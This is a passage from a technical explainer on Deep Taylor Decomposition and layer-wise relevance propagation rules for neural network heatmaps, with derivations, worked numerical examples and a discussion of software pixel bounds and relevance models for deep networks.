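$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{x_j}\; x_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

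Inactive neurons contribute nothing to the sum, and the last step uses the chain rule. The relevances in the layer below therefore have the same form, so the argument repeats down to the pixels. The root point of this version's Taylor expansion is peculiar because the additional input would have to be 0 there, although it is 1 for every image.

### The z-plus rule

In the hidden layers of a network, the inputs to a neuron are activations of other ReLUs, so they cannot be negative. The nearest root can violate this condition, as the example with a third input of zero showed. In their workshop summary, Montavon and colleagues point out that finding the nearest non-negative root requires solving an optimisation problem. They instead choose a search direction that always leads to an admissible root, though not necessarily the nearest one.

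For step 1, they reduce the inputs with positive weights and keep the others fixed:

$$v_i^{(j)} = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } w_{ij} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The segment runs from $x$ to the point where every input with a positive weight is zero and every input with a negative weight is unchanged. For the example neuron, that point is (0, 0.5, 0).

Along this segment, each input either shrinks towards zero or stays the same, so none becomes negative. At the far end, only the inhibitory inputs and the bias contribute to the weighted sum. These inputs are non-negative with negative weights, and the bias is at most zero, so the sum is at most zero (−1 in the example). Since the sum is positive at $x$, it must reach zero somewhere on the segment. Like the z rule, this argument relies on $b_j \le 0$.

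Writing $w_{ij}^+$ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, step 3 gives the z-plus rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

For the example neuron, the search direction is (1, 0, 0.5), and the positive products are 2 and 0.5. They sum to 2.5, so $t = -1.5/2.5 = -0.6$. The root is

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - 0.6,\ \ 0.5,\ \ 0.5 - 0.3) = (0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$$

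The weighted sum at the root is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The relevances are (1.2, 0, 0.3), which sum to 1.5.

For non-negative inputs, the z-plus rule is the same as LRP's existing alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which propagates relevance only through the positive products. Montavon and colleagues derive these values from the direction in which they search for a root point, rather than from a comparison of heatmaps.

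The derivation changes the criterion for a good root, however, from being nearest to the data point, which justified the w-squared rule, to being admissible, which justifies the z-plus rule. For the example neuron, the distance from the data point to the root is about 0.61 under the w-squared rule, 0.67 under the z-plus rule and 0.92 under the z rule. The w-squared root happens to have no negative coordinates here, so it is also admissible, and someone who wanted the nearest non-negative root would choose it over the z-plus root. In a table of properties, Montavon and colleagues credit only the w-squared rule with finding the nearest root in the input domain.

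### Consistency of the w-squared and z-plus rules

In the journal version of the paper, Montavon et al. (2017) state that the w-squared rule is consistent for every detection-pooling network, and that the z-plus rule is consistent for every such network with non-negative inputs. To prove both, let $q_{ij}$ stand for $w_{ij}^2$ or for $x_i w_{ij}^+$, and suppose first that no denominator is zero. Each neuron's shares then sum to its relevance, and no share is negative because $q_{ij}$ and $R_j$ are non-negative. Every step of the recursion is therefore consistent, and so is the heatmap.

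The remaining case is a denominator of zero. Under the w-squared rule, this happens only when all the weights of neuron $j$ are zero. Its weighted sum is then just the bias, which is at most zero, so the neuron is inactive and has no relevance to pass on. Under the z-plus rule, it happens only when every product $x_i w_{ij}$ is zero or negative. The bias is also at most zero, so the neuron is again inactive.

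The z-plus rule also requires the bias constraint. If the example neuron had a bias of +1 and all its inputs were zero, its activation and relevance would be 1, but there would be no nonzero input to assign that relevance to.

Networks trained without this constraint usually have some positive biases. When Montavon and colleagues applied their rules to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two large image classifiers, they treated each positive bias as another neuron that can receive relevance, by adding $\max(0, b_j)$ to the denominator. With its original inputs and a bias of +1, the example neuron has relevance 3. The inputs receive about 1.71, 0 and 0.43, and the bias receives the other 0.86. The rule conserves relevance only if we count the bias's share, which does not belong to any pixel and does not appear in the heatmap.

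The z rule is also conservative because its shares sum to one, and its denominator cannot be zero for an active neuron under the bias constraint. It is not positive, as the example shows. The z-plus rule is no longer positive if an input with a positive weight can be negative, which is one reason pixels with negative values need a different rule.

Any other non-negative $q_{ij}$ whose sum is zero only for inactive neurons would be consistent too.

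### The inhibitory input

The three rules differ most in how they score the example neuron's second input, whose weight is −1.

| Rule | Search direction | Root | Relevances | Second input, from data point to root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w-squared | (2, −1, 1) | (0.5, 0.75, 0.25) | (1, 0.25, 0.25) | rises from 0.5 to 0.75 |
| z | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.125, 0.125) | (1.5, −0.375, 0.375) | falls from 0.5 to 0.125 |
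| z-plus | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) | (1.2, 0, 0.3) | stays at 0.5 |

The w-squared rule gives the second input, which inhibits the neuron, the same positive relevance as the third input, which excites it. This makes sense only as a comparison with the root. The second input is 0.5, compared with 0.75 at the root, so the neuron is active partly because the inhibition is weak. But the relevance stays positive even when the inhibition is strong. If the second input rises to 1, the activation drops to 1, and the rule still gives that input a relevance of 1/6, because its value at the nearest root is always higher.

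Under the z rule, the second input counts as evidence against the activation. This input shrinks along with the others on the way to the origin, which on its own would raise the output by 0.375. Its relevance is therefore −0.375, and the other two inputs share 1.875, which is more than the neuron's whole activation. Only this result of the three fits the convention that negative relevance marks contrary evidence. Samek and colleagues illustrate that convention with a classifier for urban scenes, where buildings and cars should have positive relevance and trees negative relevance.

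Under the z-plus rule, the second input has no relevance because the root leaves it unchanged. It still lowers the activation from 2 to 1.5, which reduces the total relevance that the other two inputs share. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 1, their relevances shrink from 1.2 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2, and its own stays at zero. Someone who saw only the relevances could not tell an inhibitory input from one that was not connected to the neuron.

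All three expansions are exact, so the size of the remainder is no reason to prefer one over another. The choice depends on whether one wants to compare the input with the closest inactive input, a uniformly dimmed input, or an input that has less excitation and the same inhibition.

### Search directions as assumptions about the data

Montavon and colleagues hold that the comparison should depend on the input domain. Kindermans and colleagues argued in 2016 that it should depend on how the data vary, and that the search should follow the direction in which inputs change when the feature that the neuron detects changes.

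Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) developed this into an interpretation of root points in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They divide an input into a signal, which determines the neuron's output, and a distractor, which varies for unrelated reasons and is cancelled by the trained weights. Choosing a root point then amounts to estimating the distractor, and the difference $x - \tilde{x}$ is the estimated signal. Under the z rule the estimated signal is the entire input, and under the w-squared rule it lies along the weight vector.

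They test both assumptions on a linear model with two inputs. The signal affects only the first input, while the distractor adds the same amount to both. The weights that recover the signal are (1, −1), since subtracting the second input removes the distractor. For instance, a signal of 1 and a distractor of 2 give the input (3, 2) and the output 3 − 2 = 1. The correct root is the distractor, (2, 2), which assigns relevances of 1 and 0. The z rule assigns 3 and −2, so the distractor appears in both scores. The w-squared rule assigns 0.5 to each input, although the second contains no signal.

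The z-plus rule correctly gives 1 and 0 in this case, but only because the signal happens to be confined to the input with the positive weight. If the signal were spread over both inputs, always giving the second input zero would be wrong. The signal cannot be inferred from the weights alone either. Kindermans and colleagues show that the direction of the weight vector depends largely on the distractor it has to cancel, so a negative weight may correct for noise rather than indicate that the input is evidence against anything.

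In their 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues ran a small check of this interpretation on a network with 200 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits with varying amounts of added noise. Without noise, the z rule's heatmaps were crisp, partly because the black background pixels were zero and so received no relevance. With more noise, the heatmaps deteriorated, as expected of a rule that treats the whole input as signal. They judged the heatmaps by eye and called the evaluation preliminary.

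In both papers, they instead learn the search direction for each neuron from data. This requires example inputs as well as the network, whereas the w-squared, z and z-plus rules need only the weights and the activations for the image in question.

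## The bounded-input rule for pixels

The w-squared rule suits inputs that can be any real number, and the z-plus rule suits activations that cannot be negative. Pixels fit neither description. A pixel has a darkest and a brightest possible value, and most image classifiers shift and rescale these values first, which makes many of them negative. For such inputs, Montavon and colleagues derived the z-B rule, named after their symbol for the set of admissible images:

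$$\mathcal{B} = \{x :\ l_i \le x_i \le h_i \ \text{ for every } i\}, \qquad l_i \le 0 \le h_i$$

Here $l_i$ is the lowest and $h_i$ the highest value that input $i$ can take. Geometrically, this set is a box.

### Problems with the other rules

When a neuron's inputs are pixels, the w-squared rule can expand it at a root that no image can produce. Suppose the example neuron, with weights (2, −1, 1) and bias −0.5, takes pixels between −1 (black) and 1 (white). If all three pixels are white, the neuron outputs 1.5, and the rule expands it at the nearest root, (0.5, 1.25, 0.75), where the second pixel is brighter than white.

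The z-plus rule fails when a pixel has a negative value and a positive weight. With inputs (1, 0.5, −0.5), the neuron's output is 0.5, and the third input times its weight is −0.5. The rule gives that input a negative relevance of about −0.17. The rule's search direction moves the pixel up from −0.5 towards zero, which increases the neuron's output.

The z rule's root is admissible if the bias is zero or negative, but the rule multiplies by $x_i$, so a pixel coded as zero never receives any relevance. Zero means black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and mid-grey if they run from −1 to 1. A black pixel can be good evidence, for example in the hole of a handwritten 0, but the z rule gives it no relevance when values run from 0 to 1.

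### Derivation of the z-B rule

Like the other rules, the z-B rule comes from choosing a segment, checking that it contains an admissible root, and inserting the segment's direction into the search-direction formula.

For step 1, Montavon and colleagues draw a segment from the image to a different end point for each neuron. At the end point, every input with a positive weight has its lowest value and every input with a negative weight has its highest:

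$$e_i^{(j)} = \begin{cases} l_i & \text{if } w_{ij} > 0 \\ h_i & \text{if } w_{ij} < 0 \end{cases}$$

The end point is the image in the box that gives neuron $j$ its lowest weighted sum. This image is black where the neuron responds to brightness and white where the neuron responds to darkness. Inputs with zero weight do not affect the result.

For step 2, a straight line between two points of a box never leaves the box, so every point on the segment is admissible. Let $w_{ij}^-$ be the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The weighted sum at the end point is

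$$\sum_i \big(l_i w_{ij}^+ + h_i w_{ij}^-\big) + b_j \ \le\ 0$$

because $l_i$ and $w_{ij}^-$ are at most zero, $h_i$ and $w_{ij}^+$ are at least zero, and the bias is at most zero. An active neuron has a positive sum at the image, so the sum must reach zero somewhere on the segment.

No image in the box gives a lower sum than the end point, so the segment contains a root whenever the box does. The z-B rule can therefore work with some positive biases. With a bias of +1, the example neuron has no root between the inputs (1, 0.5, 0.5) and the origin, but the z-B segment still contains an admissible root at (0, 0.75, −0.25).

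For step 3, the search direction is $v_i^{(j)} = x_i - e_i^{(j)}$. Multiplying it by the weight gives

$$q_{ij} = x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$$

The z-B rule is the general propagation rule with this $q_{ij}$, which is how far the neuron's weighted sum would fall if input $i$ alone moved to its end value. For the example neuron with inputs (1, 0.5, 0.5) and bounds −1 and 1, the end point is (−1, 1, −1). Moving the first input from 1 to −1 would lower the sum by 4, moving the second from 0.5 to 1 would lower it by 0.5, and moving the third from 0.5 to −1 would lower it by 1.5. Hence $q = (4,\ 0.5,\ 1.5)$, with a total of 6. The output only has to fall by 1.5, so each input moves a quarter of the way:

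$$\tilde{x} = (1 - 0.5,\ \ 0.5 + 0.125,\ \ 0.5 - 0.375) = (0.5,\ 0.625,\ 0.125)$$

The weighted sum there is 1 − 0.625 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0. The relevances are (1, 0.125, 0.375), which sum to 1.5.

The inhibitory second input receives a small positive relevance because it could have been brighter and inhibited the neuron more. If this input rises to 1, its highest value, its relevance falls to zero, whereas the w-squared rule would still give it 1/6. An input of zero can also receive relevance. If the third input is 0, the output is 1, and the third input receives about 0.18 because 0 is still above its lowest value.

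Like the z-plus rule, the z-B rule does not always use the nearest root. For the original inputs, its root is about 0.64 from the image, while the w-squared root is 0.61 away and also inside the box.

### Proof of consistency

Since $w_{ij} = w_{ij}^+ + w_{ij}^-$, Montavon and colleagues can rewrite $q_{ij}$ as

$$q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-$$

Both factors are nonnegative in the first product and nonpositive in the second, so $q_{ij} \ge 0$ for every image in the box. As with the w-squared and z-plus rules, this makes the rule consistent for the detection-pooling network, provided no active neuron has a zero denominator.

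The denominator is zero only if every $q_{ij}$ is zero. Each input with a nonzero weight then has its end value, and the weighted sum is at most zero, so the neuron is inactive and has no relevance to distribute. This is the only part of the proof that uses the conditions on the biases and on the signs of $l_i$ and $h_i$. The shares are non-negative as long as every pixel lies between its bounds.

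The rewritten formula contains pixel values only as distances from the bounds, so the shares do not depend on how the pixels are coded. Suppose a programmer adds 1 to every pixel value and both bounds, and lowers the bias so that the neuron's output stays the same. The distances $x_i - l_i$ and $x_i - h_i$ do not change, and neither do the relevances. Under the z rule, the same change would alter every product $x_i w_{ij}$ with a nonzero weight, which would alter the heatmap.

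### The matrix algorithm

In the supplement to their paper, Montavon and colleagues give an algorithm that handles a whole layer at once. Let $W$ be the weight matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The vectors $X$, $L$ and $H$ contain the inputs, their lower bounds and their upper bounds, and $R$ contains the neurons' relevances. $\odot$ and $\oslash$ denote entrywise multiplication and division.

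1. Split the weights into their positive part $V = W^+$ and negative part $U = W^-$.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance by its denominator: $N = R \oslash (W^\top X - V^\top L - U^\top H)$.
3. Return the input relevances $X \odot (WN) - L \odot (VN) - H \odot (UN)$.

For the example neuron, $N = 1.5/6 = 0.25$. The three terms in step 3 contribute (0.5, −0.125, 0.125), (0.5, 0, 0.25) and (0, 0.25, 0), which again add up to (1, 0.125, 0.375). The matrices $U$ and $V$ do not depend on the image, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every heatmap.

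*Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to implementing LRP, adapts the calculation to VGG-16, a large image classifier whose first layer is a convolution. The code makes copies of that layer with only the positive or only the negative weights. It runs the image and the two bounds through the appropriate copies to get the denominators, then uses automatic differentiation to compute the products in step 3. This avoids writing out the convolution as a very large matrix.

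Some implementations appear to include the bias in the denominator. The formula in the *API Reference* for RelevancePropagation.jl, a Julia package, adds $b_j$ and then subtracts its positive and negative parts. These terms cancel, so the result is the same as without the bias.

### Pixel bounds in practice

The user has to supply $l_i$ and $h_i$. The handwritten digits in Montavon's guide have values from −1 to 1, so these are the bounds. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually need different bounds for each colour. Their software first scales the colour values to between 0 and 1, then subtracts the channel's average and divides by its standard deviation. The bounds must go through the same conversion:

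$$l = \frac{0 - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}, \qquad h = \frac{1 - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

For the red channel, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so the bounds are about −2.12 and 2.25. For green they are −2.04 and 2.43, and for blue −1.80 and 2.64. Each colour value is a separate input with its own relevance, and Montavon's code adds the three to get one score per pixel.

In Zennit, a Python library for LRP, the rule is called ZBox and takes the two bounds as arguments, either as single numbers or as one value per channel. The code in Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* computes them by applying the image's normalization to 0 and 1. This is safer than entering the bounds by hand, because wrong bounds do not cause an error. If a user keeps 0 and 1 as the bounds for a normalized image, a dark pixel may have the value −2, below the supposed minimum. Its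 $q_{ij}$ is then negative for every positive weight, and the proof of positivity no longer applies.

Bounds that are too wide preserve positivity but change the explanation. Examples on Zennit's installation page and for RelevancePropagation.jl use −3 and 3. With these bounds, the example neuron's relevances change from (1, 0.125, 0.375) to about (0.86, 0.27, 0.38), which more than doubles the inhibitory input's score. As the bounds move further out in both directions, the pixel values have less and less influence, and the shares approach the ratio of the absolute weights, 2 : 1 : 1.

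In the Zennit discussion *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, a maintainer also warns that setting the bounds far below the data's range can make heatmaps unstable. In exact arithmetic, a lower $l_i$ can only increase the denominator, so the formula alone does not explain the instability.

In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommended the DTD rules as the default, with z-B for pixels and z-plus for the hidden layers. Current software often combines z-B with other rules. For instance, the EpsilonGammaBox preset in Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* applies z-B to the first layer and two other LRP rules to the layers above. The heatmap can then contain negative relevances, because z-B divides a negative $R_j$ into negative shares. In Montavon's guide, the heatmap for a photograph of a castle shows positive relevance on the castle's outline and negative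 relevance on a traffic sign, which must come from the rules used in the higher layers.

### The epsilon stabilizer

The terms $-l_i w_{ij}^+$ and $-h_i w_{ij}^-$ resemble the small number $\epsilon$ that Bach and colleagues' earlier epsilon rule adds to the denominator of the z rule. This number has the same sign as the denominator and prevents division by something close to zero. Montavon and colleagues note the similarity but point out that their own terms serve to make relevances positive.

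The z-B terms appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the shares still sum to one. The epsilon rule changes only the denominator and therefore loses relevance. For the example neuron, the z rule's denominator is 2. Adding $\epsilon = 0.5$ shrinks the relevances from (1.5, −0.375, 0.375) to (1.2, −0.3, 0.3). Their sum falls from 1.5, the neuron's output, to 1.2, and the second relevance is still negative.

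Implementations of z-B usually also need a stabilizer in the denominator, because the denominator can be exactly zero for an inactive neuron and a computer cannot evaluate 0/0. Montavon's code adds $10^{-9}$, and Zennit's default is $10^{-6}$. These values are unrelated to the root point and too small to noticeably affect the total relevance.

### The one-layer MNIST experiment

Montavon and colleagues tested the w-squared and z-B rules on the same MNIST network, with 400 hidden neurons, that they used for sensitivity analysis and nearest-root Taylor decomposition. Each input was a 28 × 56 pixel image, and the digit to detect, from 0 to 3, appeared next to a distractor from 4 to 9. They trained the network to output 100 whenever a digit from 0 to 3 was present, so the total relevance should be about the same for every positive example.

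Training kept all biases at zero or below, as the theory requires. Black pixels had the value −0.5 and white pixels 1.5, and the z-B rule used these values as its bounds.

| Method | Sum of the relevances | Negative relevances | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | no meaningful total | none | unbalanced and incomplete, with much relevance on the empty border |
| Nearest-root Taylor | well below the output | few | selective but incomplete |
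| w-squared | equal to the output | none | blurred and not perfectly aligned with the digit |
| z-B | equal to the output | none | blurred, but complete and well aligned |

All four methods placed most of the relevance around the target digit. The z-B rule spread it over more pixels than the nearest-root method did and gave fewer pixels very high scores.

The formulas can explain the difference in alignment. Under the w-squared rule, each hidden neuron distributes its relevance in a fixed pattern, regardless of where the strokes are. Under the z-B rule, the pattern depends on the image. With these bounds, $q_{ij}$ is $2w_{ij}$ for a pure white pixel with a positive weight, $2|w_{ij}|$ for a pure black pixel with a negative weight, and zero for other pure white or black pixels. Relevance therefore goes only to pixels whose colour helps activate the neuron, including black background pixels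 where ink would have inhibited it. In Montavon's guide, which uses a different digit classifier, two bars of background beside a 3 receive relevance, and he suggests that ink there would have turned the 3 into an 8.

Montavon and colleagues checked conservation by plotting the sum of each heatmap's relevances against the network's output. This was a real test of the nearest-root method, because nothing guarantees that its remainder is small. The w-squared and z-B rules could have failed only through a programming error or rounding, because each neuron's shares sum to one by construction. The same network would pass even if $q_{ij}$ consisted of random positive numbers. The two rules' formulas also guarantee that no relevance is negative.

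Neither check shows that the network relied on the highlighted pixels. The position of the relevance is better evidence, because the experimenters knew which digit was the target and a uniform heatmap would not match its position. However, Montavon and colleagues judged the positions by eye, and in this experiment they did not test whether altering the highlighted pixels lowered the output.

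## Extending the derivation to deep networks

In the detection-pooling network, a hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation, which gives DTD a known function to expand. This equality no longer holds once the network has a second layer of ReLUs.

Consider two detection-pooling layers, one on top of the other. The lower layer computes detection neurons $x_j$ from the inputs $x_i$ and pools them in groups, which gives several pooled neurons $x_k$. The upper layer computes detection neurons $x_l$ from the $x_k$ and adds them up to get the output. The first steps down from the output are the same as before. Each upper detection neuron has relevance $R_l = x_l$, and the z-plus rule divides it among the pooled neurons:

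$$R_k = \sum_l \frac{x_k w_{kl}^+}{s_l}\, R_l$$

Here $s_l$ is the total excitation of neuron $l$, meaning the sum of its positive products $x_{k'} w_{k'l}^+$ over all pooled neurons $k'$.

To propagate relevance further down, DTD has to expand $R_k$ as a function of the inputs $x_i$. The inputs affect $R_k$ through $x_k$, through the other pooled neurons in the denominators, and through every $R_l$. Montavon and colleagues write that this function may be unknown but may still exist. Samek and colleagues say it exists, because the activations in one layer determine everything that the network and the propagation rules compute above it. But the function contains the entire forward pass from that layer to the output and the entire backward pass down again, so searching for its root would bring back the problems of expanding the whole network at once.

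Montavon and colleagues approximate $R_k$ with a relevance model, a simpler function that they know how to decompose. They propose two such models. Both have the same form as the detection-pooling network, so its propagation rules also apply to them.

### The min-max relevance model

The min-max model is a small network that learns to predict $R_k$:

$$y_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i v_{ij} + a_j\Big), \qquad \hat{R}_k = \sum_j y_j$$

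The units $y_j$ and weights $v_{ij}$ belong to the relevance model and do not occur in the original network. The bias $a_j$ depends on the relevances in the layer above:

$$a_j = \min\Big(0,\ \sum_l R_l v_{lj} + d_j\Big)$$

Training chooses $v_{ij}$, $v_{lj}$ and $d_j$ to minimise the mean squared error over the data,

$$\min\ \big\langle (\hat{R}_k - R_k)^2 \big\rangle$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance that the rule in the layer above actually assigned.

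A unit's bias can only inhibit it. Suppose the unit's weighted sum of inputs is 3, one upper neuron affects its bias with weight $v_{lj} = 1$, and $d_j = -5$. If the upper neuron has relevance 2, the bias is −3 and the unit is inactive. If the upper neuron has relevance 6, the bias is zero and $y_j = 3$. The unit is active only if its inputs match its pattern and the neurons above it have enough relevance. For example, an ear-like shape in the background of a photograph should get no relevance if the higher layers detected no animal there.

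Since $a_j$ is never positive, the model satisfies the bias constraint of the one-layer derivation. Each unit gets the relevance $R_j = y_j$, and the w-squared, z-plus or z-B rule passes it to the inputs, with $v_{ij}$ in place of $w_{ij}$. The inputs' relevances then sum to the prediction $\hat{R}_k$ instead of $R_k$. If the true relevance is 10 and the model predicts 9.5, the heatmap's total is 0.5 too low.

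The expansion also treats $a_j$ as a constant, although the relevances $R_l$ used to compute it depend on the inputs. Montavon and colleagues justify this by saying that the dependence is weak. Another weakness is that accurate predictions do not determine the weights. If two inputs have the same value in every training image, the model can put the weight on either one or split it between them, which gives identical predictions but different heatmaps. The training problem is also non-convex in general, so two training runs may end in different solutions.

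The main practical obstacle is the computation needed to train a relevance model for each neuron of a large network, which may itself have taken weeks or months to train.

### The training-free relevance model

The second model needs no training because it uses the original network's own weights. It allows for several kinds of pooling by writing the pooled neuron as a norm:

$$x_k = \|\{x_j\}\|_p$$

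For $p = 1$ this is the sum of the activations, and as $p$ grows it approaches their maximum. The derivation assumes that the z-plus rule has already explained the layer above, so $R_k$ has the form given at the start of this section. Taking $x_k$ out of the sum gives

$$R_k = x_k\, d_k, \qquad d_k = \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+ R_l}{s_l}$$

The factor $d_k$ describes how much relevance the layers above assign per unit of activation. Next, $x_k$ is the sum of the detection neurons times a pooling ratio $c_k$:

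$$x_k = \Big(\sum_j x_j\Big)\, c_k, \qquad c_k = \frac{\|\{x_j\}\|_p}{\|\{x_j\}\|_1}$$

Together, these give

$$R_k = \Big(\sum_j x_j\Big)\, c_k\, d_k$$

Up to this point, everything is exact. The approximation is to treat $c_k$ and $d_k$ as constants when the activations $x_j$ change.

For sum-pooling, $c_k$ is always 1. For other kinds of pooling, Montavon and colleagues point out that the ratio $c_k$ stays the same if all activations in the pool grow by the same factor or swap places. With max-pooling, for example, the ratio is 3/4 for activations of 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 6 and 2. If only the first activation changes, from 3 to 5, the ratio rises to 5/6. They argue that in a large pool, independent changes mostly amount to swaps.

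They argue that the pool affects $d_k$ most directly through $x_k$, which is one of many terms in each denominator. If $x_k$ contributes one of a hundred equal terms, setting it to zero lowers the denominator by only 1%. This argument leaves out the numerator, where $R_l$ also depends on $x_k$, and can do so strongly if the upper neuron is close to its threshold.

### Why the constant cancels

Let $C = c_k d_k$ be the combined constant. The relevance model is then $C \sum_j x_j$, which differs from the pooled sum in the one-layer network only by the factor $C$. Its only admissible root is again the origin, and its slope is $C$ in every direction, so $R_j = C x_j$. Since $C = R_k / \sum_{j'} x_{j'}$, this becomes

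$$R_j = \frac{x_j}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'}}\, R_k$$

Each detection neuron gets a share of the pooled neuron's relevance in proportion to its activation.

The proportional rule also applies to max-pooling, where it differs from an exact expansion. If a pool has activations of 3 and 2.9, small changes in the second do not affect the maximum, so the slope for that neuron is zero and an exact expansion assigns all the relevance to the first. Bach and colleagues' original LRP paper used this winner-take-all rule. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend the proportional rule because it makes the explanation continuous. Under winner-take-all, raising the second activation from 2.9 to 3.1 would move all the relevance from one neuron to the other.

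The relevance of a detection neuron is now a known function of the inputs:

$$R_j = C \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Multiplying a function by a positive constant does not move its roots, so any search direction $v^{(j)}$ leads to the same root as in the one-layer network. The slopes become $C w_{ij}$. The first-order term for input $i$ is therefore

$$C w_{ij}\,\big(x_i - \tilde{x}_i^{(j)}\big) = C w_{ij}\, \frac{v_i^{(j)}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}^{(j)} w_{i'j}}\, x_j = \frac{v_i^{(j)} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}^{(j)} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

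because $C x_j = R_j$. This is the search-direction formula again, so the one-layer rules return unchanged and nobody has to compute $C$.

For example, the neuron with inputs (1, 0.5, 0.5), weights (2, −1, 1) and bias −0.5 has an activation of 1.5. Suppose the layers above give it a relevance of 4.5, so that $C = 3$. The function to expand then has weights (6, −3, 3) and bias −1.5. Under the z-plus rule, the root is still (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), and the relevances are 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, 0 and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, three times those in the one-layer case.

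### Why every layer but the first uses z-plus

The derivation requires the relevance in each layer to equal the activation times a positive factor. The z-plus rule preserves this form in the next layer down, because every share of relevance it assigns has the activation $x_k$ and a non-negative weight as factors. We can therefore apply the same model to that layer, use z-plus again, and continue down to the pixels.

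The w-squared and z-B rules do not preserve this form, because they can give positive relevance to a hidden neuron whose activation is zero, and zero times any finite factor is still zero. The z rule keeps the activation as a factor, but the number multiplying it can be negative. Even so, Samek and colleagues later extended the argument to the z rule and two of its variants.

The inputs to the first layer are pixels, whose relevances are not decomposed further. These relevances can therefore have any form, so Montavon and colleagues allow the w-squared or z-B rule in that layer.

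The choice of z-plus for the hidden layers thus rests partly on the fact that hidden activations are non-negative, which the one-layer derivation already used. It also rests on the fact that the approximation works only when the layer above uses a rule of this kind. This second reason is one of convenience and does not help determine which heatmap is right.

### Relevance as activation times a constant

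In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues leave out the pooling ratio and make the simpler assumption that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, so $R_l = C_l x_l$ for an upper neuron $l$. They call the result a relevance neuron, since it is an ordinary ReLU neuron with its weights and bias multiplied by $C_l$.

At the output the assumption is exact with a constant of 1, because the output neuron's relevance is its activation. For the layers below, they argue step by step. If the assumption holds for the neurons $l$ and the z-plus rule propagates their relevance, a neuron $k$ one layer down has the relevance $R_k = C_k x_k$ with

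$$C_k = \sum_l w_{kl}^+\ \frac{\max\big(0,\ \sum_{k'} x_{k'} w_{k'l} + b_l\big)}{s_l}\ C_l$$

The derivation treats $C_k$ as approximately constant because the activation $x_k$ affects it only after being "diluted by two nested sums". The same reasoning then applies to the next layer down.

The formula shows when the approximation is good. The fraction is the upper neuron's activation divided by its total excitation $s_l$. If the neuron has no negative weights and no bias, the two are equal and the fraction is always 1, so $C_k$ is exactly constant if the $C_l$ are. But if all the upper layers are like this, the network is linear above neuron $k$, because activations are never negative, and DTD would hardly be needed. With inhibition, the fraction depends on how strong the inhibition is relative to the excitation.

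The dilution argument also considers one activation at a time. Moving to a root reduces that activation to zero, and the inputs that change along the way usually feed other neurons too.

### What the approximation changes

A small example shows the error. An upper neuron computes $\max(0,\ x_1 - 0.5\,x_2)$ from two hidden neurons with activations $x_1 = x_2 = 2$. Its activation and relevance are both 1. The z-plus rule assigns all of this relevance to the first neuron because the second has a negative weight.

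If $x_2$ stays at 2, the first neuron's true relevance is $\max(0,\ x_1 - 1)$. The relevance model replaces this with $0.5\,x_1$, because the neuron's relevance (1) is half its activation (2).

| | True relevance | Relevance model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | $\max(0,\ x_1 - 1)$ | $0.5\,x_1$ |
| Root | 1 | 0 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.5 |
| First-order term at $x_1 = 2$ | 1 × (2 − 1) = 1 | 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1 |
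| Value at $x_1 = 1$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value at $x_1 = 4$ | 3 | 2 |

The two functions have the same value at the network's actual activation, but they have different roots and slopes, and their values differ at every other activation above zero. Since their first-order terms are equal, checking whether relevance is conserved cannot detect the error.

If $x_2$ really stayed fixed, the error would do no harm further down. The inputs to the first neuron would divide its relevance according to the search direction, and the constant would cancel as before. But in a network, the same inputs often feed both neurons. Let two non-negative inputs $u_1 = u_2 = 1$ produce the activations

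$$x_1 = u_1 + u_2 = 2, \qquad x_2 = 2u_2 = 2$$

The output is then $u_1 + u_2 - u_2 = u_1$. The second input has no effect on the output because it excites and inhibits the upper neuron equally. The first hidden neuron's true relevance equals the output, $u_1$, and expanding it at a root gives the inputs relevances of 1 and 0. The relevance model replaces this true relevance with $0.5\,(u_1 + u_2)$, and the z-plus rule then gives each input 0.5, so half of the relevance goes to the input that has no effect.

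Both results are non-negative and sum to the output. The z rule, which the original argument for the training-free model does not cover, gives 1 and 0 here. It assigns relevance 2 to the first hidden neuron and −1 to the second, and the amounts these neurons pass to the second input cancel.

Sixt and Landgraf object that no global constant can exist, because a different input can lead to a completely different output and so to different relevances. They allow that a constant could be a correct local approximation if the root stays in the same linear region as the input. In the example, however, the true factor varies even within one linear region. It is $1 - 0.5\,x_2/x_1$, which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when $x_1$ rises from 2 to 3. The model's root at $x_1 = 0$ also lies outside that region, which ends at $x_1 = 1$. Sixt and Landgraf tested how often roots fall outside the input's linear region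 in a small random network.

### The two-layer MNIST experiment

Montavon and colleagues compared both relevance models on the task from their one-layer experiment, detecting a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor. The new network summed the activations of 400 lower-layer detection neurons in groups of four to get 100 pooled neurons. These fed another 400 detection neurons, whose summed activations were the output. All biases were again zero or negative.

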